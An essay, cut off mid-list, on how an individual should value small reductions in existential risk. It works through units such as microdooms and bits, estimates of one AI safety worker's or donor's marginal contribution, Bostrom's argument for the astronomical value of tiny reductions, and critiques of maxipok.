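# How individuals should value small contributions to reducing existential risk

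## What counts as a small reduction in existential risk

An existential risk threatens to end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) wrote that estimates of 10% to 20% for this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but that they relied heavily on subjective judgment.

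One person can change total existential risk only slightly, whether through work, donations or voting. Philosophers disagree about how much such a change is worth and what someone who could make it is obliged to do. The disagreement is partly about ethics and partly about units, because a change that looks negligible in one unit can look fairly large in another.

### Existential catastrophe and extinction

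The term "existential risk" goes back to Bostrom's 2002 article *Existential Risks*, which already defined it to cover more than extinction. His later paper sorts existential catastrophes into four kinds. In the first, humanity dies out early. In the second, it survives but never reaches technological maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it. In the third, it reaches maturity in a dismal and irreparable form. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) gives examples in which people go on living, such as a totalitarian regime that advanced technology keeps in power permanently, or climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people.

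Only premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, since humanity will eventually die out anyway, at the latest in the heat death of the universe. Greaves adds that it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolve into a different species, or if an equally intelligent and sentient successor takes our place. She suggests that a loss could count as existential if it removes at least 90% of the expected value of humanity's future, though a threshold of 50% would also be reasonable. Because the concept is vague, she accepts an equally vague definition.

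Journalists and researchers both confuse existential catastrophe with extinction. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) refers to this as a chance of extinction in its headline, although its opening paragraph uses Ord's term. The difference matters for small contributions because someone who makes a permanent world dictatorship slightly less likely has reduced existential risk, but may not have changed the risk of extinction. Counting the lives that a reduction saves from extinction also requires knowing how much of the one in six is extinction.

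### A contribution is a difference between two probabilities

Suppose a doctor, Amina, is thinking of leaving her hospital for a job in pandemic preparedness. If the risk of existential catastrophe this century would be 20% without her work and 19.999% with it, her counterfactual contribution is the difference, 0.001 percentage points. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) is a question posted on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One commenter there measured a whole field's contribution the same way, by subtracting the risk in our world from the risk in a world without existential risk researchers.

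Amina's contribution is the difference between the risk with her work and the risk without it, not the change in risk between when she starts and when she retires. If a new arms race raises the risk to 25% during her career, and it would have reached 25.001% without her, she has contributed just as much as in the first story. Not everything she does in the job counts, because if she had turned it down, the organisation might have hired someone nearly as good, who would have achieved most of the same results.

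The probabilities here are degrees of belief. Bostrom uses the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the current evidence. His analogy is a cave that may or may not house a hungry lion, which is unsafe for you as long as you cannot tell. But new evidence can lower this credence even when nobody has done anything to prevent a catastrophe. If astronomers discover that a feared asteroid will miss the Earth, the probability of catastrophe falls, but they have not made anyone safer, because the asteroid was never going to hit. Greaves considers the reverse case, in which a world dictatorship is already permanent but its subjects do not know it. When they find out, their estimate of humanity's prospects collapses, but intuitively the catastrophe happened at the takeover. She leans towards a definition based on what an event would bring about, ignoring what it would merely be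 a sign of. A contribution to reducing risk likewise needs to be defined by what it causes.

Nobody can measure such a difference directly. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that randomised trials are impossible because we cannot try different strategies in several worlds. We have to rely on models and judgment, and the uncertainty about the level of risk is far larger than the changes we are trying to estimate. The typical estimates that Bostrom cites span ten percentage points, which is ten thousand times Amina's contribution. I don't think this uncertainty alone would make the exercise useless, but it is not the only problem.

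Someone can know that an action slightly reduces existential risk without knowing the total risk precisely. Uncertainty about the total matters more when the reduction is estimated as a share of it, because any error in the total carries over to the estimate.

### Percentages, microdooms, basis points and bits

Amina's 0.001 percentage points are an absolute reduction, an amount subtracted from the starting risk. A relative reduction is a share of the starting risk. Her starting risk is 20%, so her relative reduction is 0.001 divided by 20, or 0.005%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) writes that if the starting risk is *r*, an absolute reduction by *f* leaves *r* − *f*, while a relative reduction by *f* leaves (1 − *f*)*r*. He notes that people who talk about cutting a risk by some percentage usually mean a relative reduction.

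When a risk is small, even a large relative reduction is a small absolute one. Ord put the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million. Eliminating it would be a 100% relative reduction in asteroid risk, but an absolute reduction only a tenth the size of Amina's.

It is easy to make mistakes with figures that have this many zeros, so smaller units help. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Eliminating the asteroid risk would be worth one microdoom, and Amina's contribution is 10 microdooms. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms, so Amina contributes a tenth of a basis point.

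Orloff and Bloom, in *Bayesian Updating*, notes for a course at MIT, define the odds of an event as its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Here, "survival" means getting through the century without an existential catastrophe. A 20% risk makes the odds of survival 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Amina's work raises them to 0.80001 / 0.19999, or about 4.00025 to 1.

The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one to the log odds, a step called a bit. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, gives these values: 50% is 0 bits, 67% is 1 bit, 80% is 2 bits and 89% is 3 bits. So Amina's world starts at 2 bits, and she moves it to roughly 2.00009. Equal steps in bits are unequal steps in probability. Adding one bit raises a probability of 50% by about 17 percentage points, but raises one of 80% by only about 9.

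It follows that 10 microdooms do not convert into a fixed number of bits, or into a fixed relative reduction. Both depend on how much danger humanity was in to begin with:

| Starting risk | 1% | 20% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 10 microdooms | 10 microdooms | 10 microdooms |
| In basis points | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relative reduction | 0.1% | 0.005% | about 0.001% |
| Odds of survival, to 1 | 99 → 99.1 | 4 → 4.00025 | 0.01010 → 0.01011 |
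| Gain in bits | about 0.0015 | about 0.00009 | about 0.0015 |

### Risk per century and risk over many centuries

A risk figure such as 20% means little without a stated period. Thorstad distinguishes period risk, the chance of a catastrophe in one period, such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over several periods. If the period risk *r* is constant, the cumulative risk over *N* periods is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A risk of 20% per century gives a cumulative risk of 36% over two centuries and about 89% over ten.

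Now suppose that Amina's work lowers the risk in this century but not in later ones. Humanity's probability of surviving ten centuries rises from 0.8<sup>10</sup> to 0.80001 × 0.8<sup>9</sup>, which reduces the cumulative risk by about 1.3 microdooms. Her contribution can therefore be correctly described as 10 microdooms for this century or 1.3 for the millennium. To reduce the millennium's risk by 10 microdooms through work on this century alone, she would have to reduce this century's risk by about 75.

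Writers do not always say which period a reduction in risk covers. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* collected the answers to the forum question about the price of a basis point, and found it unclear what the respondents were pricing. Most seemed to mean one basis point off this century's risk. One gave a separate range for lowering the yearly risk by one basis point every year for a century. If the century's risk is 20% and is spread evenly across the years, that would lower the century's total by about 80 basis points.

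### Expected value

Suppose a raffle has 1,000 tickets and a single prize of $5,000. Each ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $5,000 and a 999 in 1,000 chance of winning nothing. A ticket's expected value is the average of these outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which is $5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility in the same way, but uses a measure of how preferable each outcome is instead of dollars.

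The $5 is an average over possible outcomes, and no ticket actually pays that amount. An extra ticket adds $5 whether the buyer holds none or 200, because either way it raises the chance of winning by one in a thousand. Likewise, as long as the value of avoiding catastrophe stays fixed, an absolute reduction in existential risk is worth that value multiplied by the size of the reduction, whatever the starting risk. This is why Thorstad says that Bostrom's calculations about tiny reductions make sense only in absolute terms.

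For the narrowest estimate of what Amina's work is worth, suppose that the catastrophe would be extinction, that it would kill 8 billion people, and that nobody yet unborn counts. Reducing the risk by 10 microdooms would then save 80,000 lives in expectation. Guesses at what a career can achieve vary widely, and 10 is just a round number. Nobody will be able to identify 80,000 people she saved, because her work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival, and otherwise it doesn't change whether humanity survives.

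### Value, weight and attitude

Amina could accept every figure so far and still not know whether to take the job. She also has to ask how good the reduction is, how much weight to give it in her decision, and what attitude would help her act well. These questions are separate, though it is easy to assume that answering one settles the others.

Thorstad lists several ways to resist longtermists, who hold that we should give great importance to effects on the far future. His list mixes replies about value with replies about how to choose. Some replies about value are that creating additional happy people is not in itself good, or that the well-being of future people counts for less. Other replies can accept what longtermists say about value but deny that it settles the choice, because people may have a prerogative to favour their own projects, or may owe reparations that come before any duty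 to the far future. Aversion to risk could belong to either group, since one can treat it as a view about how good a gamble is or about how to choose among gambles. Thorstad warns that many of these replies will be hard to defend if reducing existential risk really is orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. He is right that the size of the difference matters, but it affects only how strong the opposing considerations must be, and a person still has to weigh them.

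For some consequentialists, expected value alone decides what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism about right action as the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. If Amina accepts this view and also thinks she must always do what has the best expected consequences, she only needs to compare expected values. Bostrom offers his maxipok rule, to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he says that there are other moral ends.

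*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* distinguishes a criterion of right and wrong from a procedure for everyday decisions. Even a strict consequentialist who accepts expected value as the criterion may do better by not calculating it day to day. On AI risk, *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* summarises a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for people who see nothing they can do that would make survival likely. It says they might change their psychology, their beliefs or their goals. Yudkowsky proposes changing the goal from humanity's survival to raising the log odds of it.

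Suppose Amina is convinced that her 10 microdooms are very good, but the new job is in another country and she looks after her ill father. She can't work out by multiplication whether it would be wrong to stay. If she goes, she will have a different difficulty, because on almost any day of her career she will see no sign that her work has changed anything. She might do best to think of herself as a member of a profession with a job to do well, or she might need some larger hope to keep going. That depends on her temperament, not on the 80,000 expected lives. She could also persuade herself that her chance of making the difference is 1 in 100. This might motivate her, but she would then be using a false number the next time she had to choose between two projects.

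## How large one person's contribution might be

Amina's 10 microdooms were only a round number. The simplest way to get a real estimate is to guess how much a whole field reduces the risk and then work out one person's part. The forecaster Nuño Sempere does this in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* because he has some intuition about what a community achieves but can't picture one researcher's tiny chance of averting a catastrophe. Several people have made such estimates for AI safety, the research and policy work to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

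### One more worker in a growing field

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* contains three models, which its author calls "extremely naive and simple". All three assume that AI carries an existential risk of more than 20%. The first assumes a workforce of 350 people, and that going from nobody to an "ideal" workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The reduction rises with the logarithm of the workforce, so each additional person contributes less than the one before. Under these assumptions, one more career averts 49 microdooms.

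A curve with this shape is

*R*(*n*) = *A* ln *n* / ln *N*

where *n* is the number of workers, *N* is the ideal number, and *A* is the total reduction that the ideal number would achieve. One more worker adds roughly the slope of the curve:

*R*′(*n*) = *A* / (*n* ln *N*)

With *A* = 0.2, *n* = 350 and *N* = 100,000, the slope is 0.2 / (350 × 11.51), or about 50 microdooms, which is within one microdoom of the published figure.

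In the formula, the next person's contribution depends heavily on the size of the current workforce, and a field ten times as large cuts it to a tenth. The ideal size has little effect, since one more career would still avert about 35 microdooms if the ideal were 10 million people instead of 100,000. Every doubling of the workforce reduces risk by the same 1.2 percentage points, whether it goes from 1 to 2 people or from 50,000 to 100,000. On this curve, the first 350 people achieve about half of the 20-point reduction, and the next 99,650 account for the other half, at an average of about one microdoom each.

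The figure of 350 is now out of date. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them in technical research. With 1,100 workers, the same formula gives about 16 microdooms. But the count covers only organisations known for safety work and leaves out academics who do similar research under another name. If the true number were 2,200, the formula would give about 8 microdooms.

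The field will probably also keep growing, as a commenter on the microdooms post pointed out. Hazem estimates that the technical side grows by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate for ten years, it would have about 7,400 people, and adding or removing one person would then change the risk by only 2.3 microdooms. How much someone joining today contributes therefore depends on when the danger comes, since she would be one of about a thousand people working on it if it comes soon but may be one of several thousand if it comes in ten years.

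Another of the three models has no diminishing returns. It assumes that each person added between 350 and 10,000 lowers the risk equally, by 10 percentage points in total, or about 10 microdooms per person. The logarithmic curve puts an additional person's contribution at five times that figure when the field has 350 workers, but at less than a quarter of it when the field has 7,400. The microdooms post concludes that on every model one more professional averts at least one microdoom. That was true for the field's size at the time, but on the logarithmic curve an additional worker averts less than one microdoom once the field grows beyond about 17,000.

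### Why the average misleads

The remaining model in the microdooms post accounts for differences between people. It assumes that the existing 350 workers together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that their impact follows a Pareto distribution in which 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact. The average is 10 percentage points divided by 350, or 286 microdooms each. But a typical professional, between the 10th and the 90th percentile, averts between 10 and 270, so nine out of ten workers avert less than the average.

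If we take the split literally, the top 35 people account for 9 of the 10 percentage points, or about 2,570 microdooms each. The other 315 share the remaining point, or about 32 microdooms each, so hardly anyone is near the average of 286.

For a newcomer who has no idea which group she will end up in, the average of 286 is the right expected value, and nearly all of it comes from her one-in-ten chance of joining the 35. But most people have some idea from their grades, publications and colleagues' reactions. Someone with some years of ordinary results should use a figure closer to 32, because the average would overstate her contribution about ninefold.

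The 286 figure has a second problem, which would remain even if everybody were equally productive. It divides the field's achievement by the number of people in it, which gives the average contribution rather than what one more person adds. On the logarithmic curve, the average is ln *n* times the next recruit's contribution. With 1,100 workers, the average is about 111 microdooms, but the next recruit adds 16 because earlier workers have already solved the most valuable problems. The 16 is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to join.

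### An estimate with sceptical inputs

Hazem, a first-year university student, made his estimate to help choose a career. He assumed that each doubling of total research effort cuts AI risk by 5% of its current level. He took the idea from a forum commenter who had suggested 5% to 10%, and he says that nobody has measured the effect.

Hazem expects his own part in that effort to be small. He expects to graduate in May 2029 and to have only about 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thinks will make the work either unnecessary or too late. He also expects to be less productive than average at first. In data from Norwegian universities, the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output, so on average they were 30% as productive as researchers overall. Hazem used 30% for his first two years and 70% for the next two. That comes to 1.7 years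 of work by an average researcher, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. He then multiplied by 30%, his guess at how much of his work would not get done without him.

One of Hazem's inputs was a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe, which he wrongly attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. In May 2026 a member told him that the group's actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Hazem left the article as it was but added a notice, and warned that other numbers in it were probably wrong too. He now endorses it only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

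He estimates that he would have to give about $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of mostly global health charities, to do as much good. That figure counts 90 billion present and future people, so it combines the size of the risk reduction with its value. The reduction alone can be calculated from his inputs. Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying that by 5%, 0.75% and 30% gives about 0.02 microdooms. Replacing the 0.75% with the correct 25% gives about 0.6 microdooms.

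Hazem's estimate is far below 16 because one person accounts for much less of the research in his model. In the microdooms model, a recruit is one worker among 1,100. In Hazem's, the person contributes about one part in 8,800 of the research, and only 30% of that counts. Those two differences account for the whole gap. The effect of safety research as a whole is almost the same in both models. If the risk is 25%, Hazem's 5% per doubling is 1.25 percentage points, compared with 1.2 in the microdooms model.

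The starting risk matters just as much. Hazem cites a 2023 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts in the field put it at 3%. Suppose there are 1,100 workers, doubling that number cuts the risk by 5%, and the recruit is average and would not be replaced. One more career then averts 0.25 microdooms using the superforecasters' estimate, 2 using the experts' and 16 using Samotsvety's. The first two figures are somewhat too low because extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe. Still, a superforecaster who accepts the rest of the model could reasonably deny that a typical career averts even one microdoom.

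### What a basis point costs

People who give money need to know what it buys. Linchuan Zhang's question to effective altruists, *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), drew prices from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions per basis point, and the respondents used very different methods:

| Price of one basis point | How the respondent reached it |
|---|---|
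| $25 million to $50 million | Looked for a price that would feel like a poor trade for either the buyer or the seller |
| $34 million to $340 million | Assumed that one fund's grants do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health grants, and worked backwards |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Zhang's own range: worked backwards from a project that people had recently come to think worth funding |
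| $154 million | Guessed how much the risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion of an assumed $50 billion |
| About $1 billion | Gut feeling |
| $3.5 billion | Multiplied $5,000 per life by the lives of 7 billion people |
| $70 billion or more | Valued the lives of present and future people, discounting later years |

The last two rows give the value of a basis point, while the others give some idea of what one costs. Only the cost matters for estimating what a donor achieves. Sempere, who gave the $70 billion answer, later explained the difference using headphones. Good headphones are worth at least $6,000 to him because they improve his mood and his work, but he can buy an excellent pair for under $500, so he would be foolish to pay $6,000. He suspects that confusing value with cost has inflated valuations of work on the long-term future.

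Zhang was comfortable funding a project at $100 million per basis point, provided the estimate was robust, and leaned weakly against funding one at $1 billion. In September 2022 Zhang warned that these numbers were off the cuff, that the true price was more likely to be higher than lower, and that too many people might come to rely on them. That last worry seems right to me, because several of the answers come from intuition and the respondents had been reading one another's answers.

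Some later figures are similar. Sempere lists the default settings of a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6 percentage points. That is 60 basis points, so each costs between $133 million and $333 million. Sempere mistakenly gives the cost as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point.

His own model supposes that the AI safety community as a whole has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. It also supposes that the community has between 300 and 10,000 members, each of whom costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year and has worked for three to seven years. These assumptions give a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. The median is about $27 million, but the mean is about $94 billion, because in some of the simulated cases the community achieves almost nothing and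 the cost per basis point becomes enormous. A donor can avoid this problem by averaging the risk reduction per dollar instead, which gives a mean of about 14 microdooms per million dollars and a median of about 4.

If reducing existential risk by one basis point costs $100 million, averting one microdoom costs $1 million, and someone who gives $10,000 a year for 30 years averts 0.3 microdooms. If a basis point costs $1 billion, the same donations avert 0.03. Zhang was willing in principle to pay the same rate for small projects, such as $100,000 for a tenth of a microdoom, but did not know how anyone could robustly estimate an effect that small.

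These prices also provide a check on the career models. Five years of work at $100,000 a year cost $500,000. If that work averts 16 microdooms, the cost per basis point is about $3 million, roughly a thirtieth of the price at which Zhang was comfortable. We should expect some gap, because Zhang was pricing the last project worth funding and the best ones should be cheaper. Money also cannot always produce another capable researcher. But a thirtyfold gap is hard to explain by these factors alone, which is some reason to think that 16 is too high for an ordinary recruit.

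### The field's total effect

All the top-down estimates depend on how much the field reduces the risk, and the people making them disagree widely about that. The microdooms post attributes a reduction of 10 percentage points to 350 people. Sempere's upper bound for the whole community is 2 points, because larger figures seemed clearly too high to him. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned his work, suspects that the true effect could be larger. One person who replied to Zhang said they would be at least twice as worried about AI if the existential risk research community, then perhaps 100 people, had never existed. If that meant a risk of 20% instead of 10%, those 100 people would have averted an average of 1,000 microdooms each.

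Any error in the estimated total risk reduction changes the individual's share proportionally. If the ideal workforce would lower the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 20, the 16 microdooms become 1.6. Sempere's range is wider still, from 67 microdooms each (a 2% reduction shared among 300 people) to 0.01 (a 0.01% reduction shared among 10,000), and no existing measurement rules out either extreme.

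### Replaceable people and short-lived research

In the logarithmic model, "one more career" means the workforce grows from 1,100 to 1,101. Someone who takes a post that another person would have filled doesn't enlarge the workforce, so only the difference between the two candidates' work counts. Hazem's 30% fits a case where the other candidate would have done 70% as well. That would cut 16 microdooms to just under 5.

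Hazem found no measurement of replaceability, but he cites growth figures from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. Applications there grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of people who end up doing research grows only 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this as evidence that newcomers are not fully replaceable. It could equally be evidence that they are, because a programme that turns away more applicants every year will easily fill a place that somebody declines. A lot depends on how good the rejected applicants are and what they do next. If someone who loses a place to a newcomer finds another job in AI safety, the field still gains a person. Sempere suggests comparing applicants who barely got into a fellowship with those who barely missed, which would at least show how much a place changes what people go on to do.

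Even an irreplaceable researcher can also achieve little if her results are obsolete by the time they are needed. In a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel points out that AI changes faster than global health, so estimates of what a given kind of work achieves go out of date sooner. Her example is research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand how AI models work internally.

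Suppose that research loses half its usefulness every two years and that the danger arrives in six. Work done today will then keep an eighth of its usefulness, and work done just before the danger will keep all of it. If someone works steadily for the six years, her research will retain about 42% of its total usefulness when the danger arrives. The two-year figure is invented, and some research stays useful much longer, for instance when later methods build on it. Making a discovery sooner than others would have can also help, but only if the danger comes before they would have made it.

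### Work that raises the risk

Every estimate so far has assumed that the work helps. Commenting on Hazem's model in April 2026, Yudkowsky argued that the whole difficulty is making one's impact positive. He thinks even worthless research does harm by taking attention from better work, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. Michael Dickens, another commenter, believes much past safety research was harmful because it made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development.

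*When is AI safety research harmful* describes how safety research could do harm by making AI systems more useful, so that companies are more likely to deploy them. If safety is very hard to achieve, some of the systems that look safe enough to deploy will not be. The danger is smaller if safety comes in degrees, so that each additional piece of research makes failures milder. A person's contribution also depends on the type of research, because highly theoretical work might never get done otherwise, while somebody else would probably have done much of the empirical work anyway. Similarly, a person who does harmful work that others would have done adds little to the risk.

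Sempere raises the different possibility that warnings about powerful AI attract people who want the power. He notes that the rationality community, which is closely connected with AI safety, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success drew in less scrupulous imitators. In reply, he suggests that a donor could choose work with little potential for harm. He thinks interpretability may qualify, although that would not solve the problem of drawing attention to AI. He also suggests that AI may already get so much attention that further warnings make no difference.

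Neither side can measure the harm, but its effect on a person's expected contribution is easy to calculate. Suppose Amina thinks her work has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 10 microdooms and a 40% chance of raising it by 10. In pandemic preparedness, she might do harm by drawing attention to a dangerous method. Her expected contribution is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 microdooms, a fifth of the original estimate. In general, if the harm would be as large as the benefit and has probability *q*, her expected contribution is the benefit multiplied by 1 − 2*q*. It falls to 1 microdoom when *q* is 45% and to zero when *q* is 50%. With a 40% chance of harm, her expected contribution would be negative if the possible harm were 20 microdooms instead of 10.

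Estimates of *q* vary. In reply to Dickens, Hazem wondered about a 10% chance of harm, which would leave 80% of the benefit. Another commenter reported Rethink Priorities' default settings for a small project on AI misalignment, which are a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. If harms and benefits are equal in size, the 70% figure would leave 40% of the benefit.

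Dickens doubts that adjusting such numbers is the best response. He would tell people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why past work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. The arithmetic partly supports him. If Amina chose her project more carefully and reduced the chance of harm from 40% to 30%, her expected contribution would rise from 2 microdooms to 4. She would have to double her output to get the same improvement by working harder.

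The discounts can also be combined. Multiplying the 16 microdooms for one more worker among 1,100 by 30% for replaceability and 42% for obsolescence leaves about 2. A 40% chance that the work does equal harm instead reduces the expected contribution to 0.4. Each of these factors is a guess, and a person's ability could outweigh any one of them. Under the Pareto model's split, someone in the top tenth does nine times as much as the average worker, which would raise her contribution to 3.6.

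## The argument that tiny reductions have great value

Bostrom concluded in a 2013 paper that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or a hundredth of a microdoom, is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. This implies that averting even 0.4 microdooms, the heavily discounted estimate for one more AI safety worker, would be an enormous achievement.

His argument has four premises:

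- A good life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person exists yet.
- Value adds up across people, so twice as many equally good lives are twice as good.
- If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives.
- The way to compare acts is by their expected value.

Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts, explains where the 10<sup>16</sup> comes from. Bostrom imagines a stable population of a billion people on Earth for the next billion years. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of 100 years each. The figure leaves out space colonisation and minds that run on computers, either of which could make it far larger. One millionth of one percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, so the expected gain is

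10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

At this rate, one microdoom is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Even the 0.02 microdooms that follow from Hazem's sceptical inputs would be worth 200 million lives.

The conclusion holds even if the future population is much smaller. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, cites Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who expect at least 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) future people on very conservative assumptions. On that estimate, Bostrom's reduction would still be worth a million lives.

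Counting lives equally, whenever they are lived, matters much more. Governments usually discount future benefits, counting them a little less for each year of delay. At only 1% a year, Bostrom's billion years of human life would count for about as much as a billion lives today, and his reduction would be worth 10 lives. One reason for discounting is that money can earn interest. That can justify postponing some spending, but the interest won't help if humanity dies out before the money is spent. The other reason is that people are impatient, but impatience about one's own pleasures hardly justifies caring less about someone else because he will be born later.

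Thorstad objects that the 10<sup>−8</sup> reduction must apply to the risk over the whole billion years, which is much harder to achieve than it sounds. Other critics reject the use of expected value when probabilities are this small.

### Maxipok and what it leaves out

If avoiding existential catastrophe is worth this much, an impartial person might do best to aim only at that. This is the idea behind maxipok, the rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a war that kills billions matters only insofar as it makes an existential catastrophe more likely. It also doesn't matter under this rule whether the surviving civilisation is excellent or mediocre, provided it has not lost most of its potential.

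MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare an act *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the person wastes her time or money. *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The gain from the act is

(*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*)*K<sub>b</sub>* + *P<sub>x</sub>*(*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*)

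The first term is the act's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. Maxipok looks only at the first.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. The world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Following Maxipok would mean forming the world government, even though this makes the expected outcome worse by 4.

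The same formula applies to small contributions. If the starting risk is 20%, someone who increased the value of the future, given survival, by 1.25 parts in a million would do as much good as someone who averted one microdoom.

Bostrom had partly anticipated this. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and suggested that many good enough civilisations would approach the best possible one over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they would. A dictator with permanent control of the world might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it so that he would not have to change. Very rich people who ran out of selfish things to buy might spend the rest of their money on mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. Different groups could also divide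 up the resources and use some well and some badly.

Another possible defence of maxipok is that value might have an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future with a hundred billion happy and free people, little suffering and a flourishing natural world. Their common-sense intuition is that no better future would justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of the better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value levels off in this way, most decent futures are close to the best, and securing one of them is nearly all that matters. MacAskill and Assadi find this an inadequate basis for maxipok. It would also be an awkward defence for Bostrom, because multiplying a probability by 10<sup>16</sup> lives assumes that each life adds the same value, which is false if value levels off.

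A supporter of maxipok could still argue that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe will fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some choices made this century may become permanent, such as the rules of a world government, the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space.

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) claims that if humanity survives, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of the value it could. In essays published with Forethought, a research organisation, he distinguishes the probability of surviving the century without a near-total loss of value from the expected value of the future if humanity survives. Suppose the first is 80% and the second is 10% of the best achievable. Eliminating all existential risk would raise the expected value of the future by a quarter, whereas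 raising the second from 10% to 20% would double it.

That shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how much a person can do about it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest, for example, campaigning for major treaties to lapse unless governments renew them. The effect of such a campaign on civilisation a million years from now is even harder to estimate than the number of microdooms a career averts.

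### Counting only people alive now

Someone who finds these estimates too speculative can count only people alive today, which is how the earlier figure of about 80,000 lives for Amina's 10 microdooms was calculated. With a more exact population of 8.2 billion, reducing extinction risk by one microdoom saves 8,200 lives in expectation. Amina's 10 microdooms are then worth 82,000 lives, and 0.4 microdooms are worth about 3,300. These are tiny fractions of Bostrom's figures, but few people ever have the chance to save 3,300 lives.

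On this count, a one-basis-point reduction in extinction risk is worth 820,000 lives. If other charities can save a life for $5,000, a donor would save more lives in expectation by reducing extinction risk, as long as a basis point costs less than $4.1 billion. Someone who gives $10,000 a year for 30 years could save 60 lives through those charities. The same money would save about 2,500 lives in expectation if a basis point costs $100 million, and about 250 if it costs $1 billion.

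These figures are somewhat too favourable to reducing extinction risk. Most adults alive today will have died of something else before a catastrophe in 2090, so preventing it would save far fewer than 8.2 billion of today's people. Extinction would also kill people of all ages, who on average have fewer years left than the young children the best health charities mostly save. And some of the existential risk people hope to reduce is not extinction risk. A donor who expects to pay $1 billion per basis point has a margin of about a factor of four for these corrections, while one who expects to pay $100 million has a margin of about a factor of 40.

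### What a government's cost-benefit test supports

Shulman and Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

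They propose a package of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, better laboratory safety, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to the United States:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so the package reduces each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
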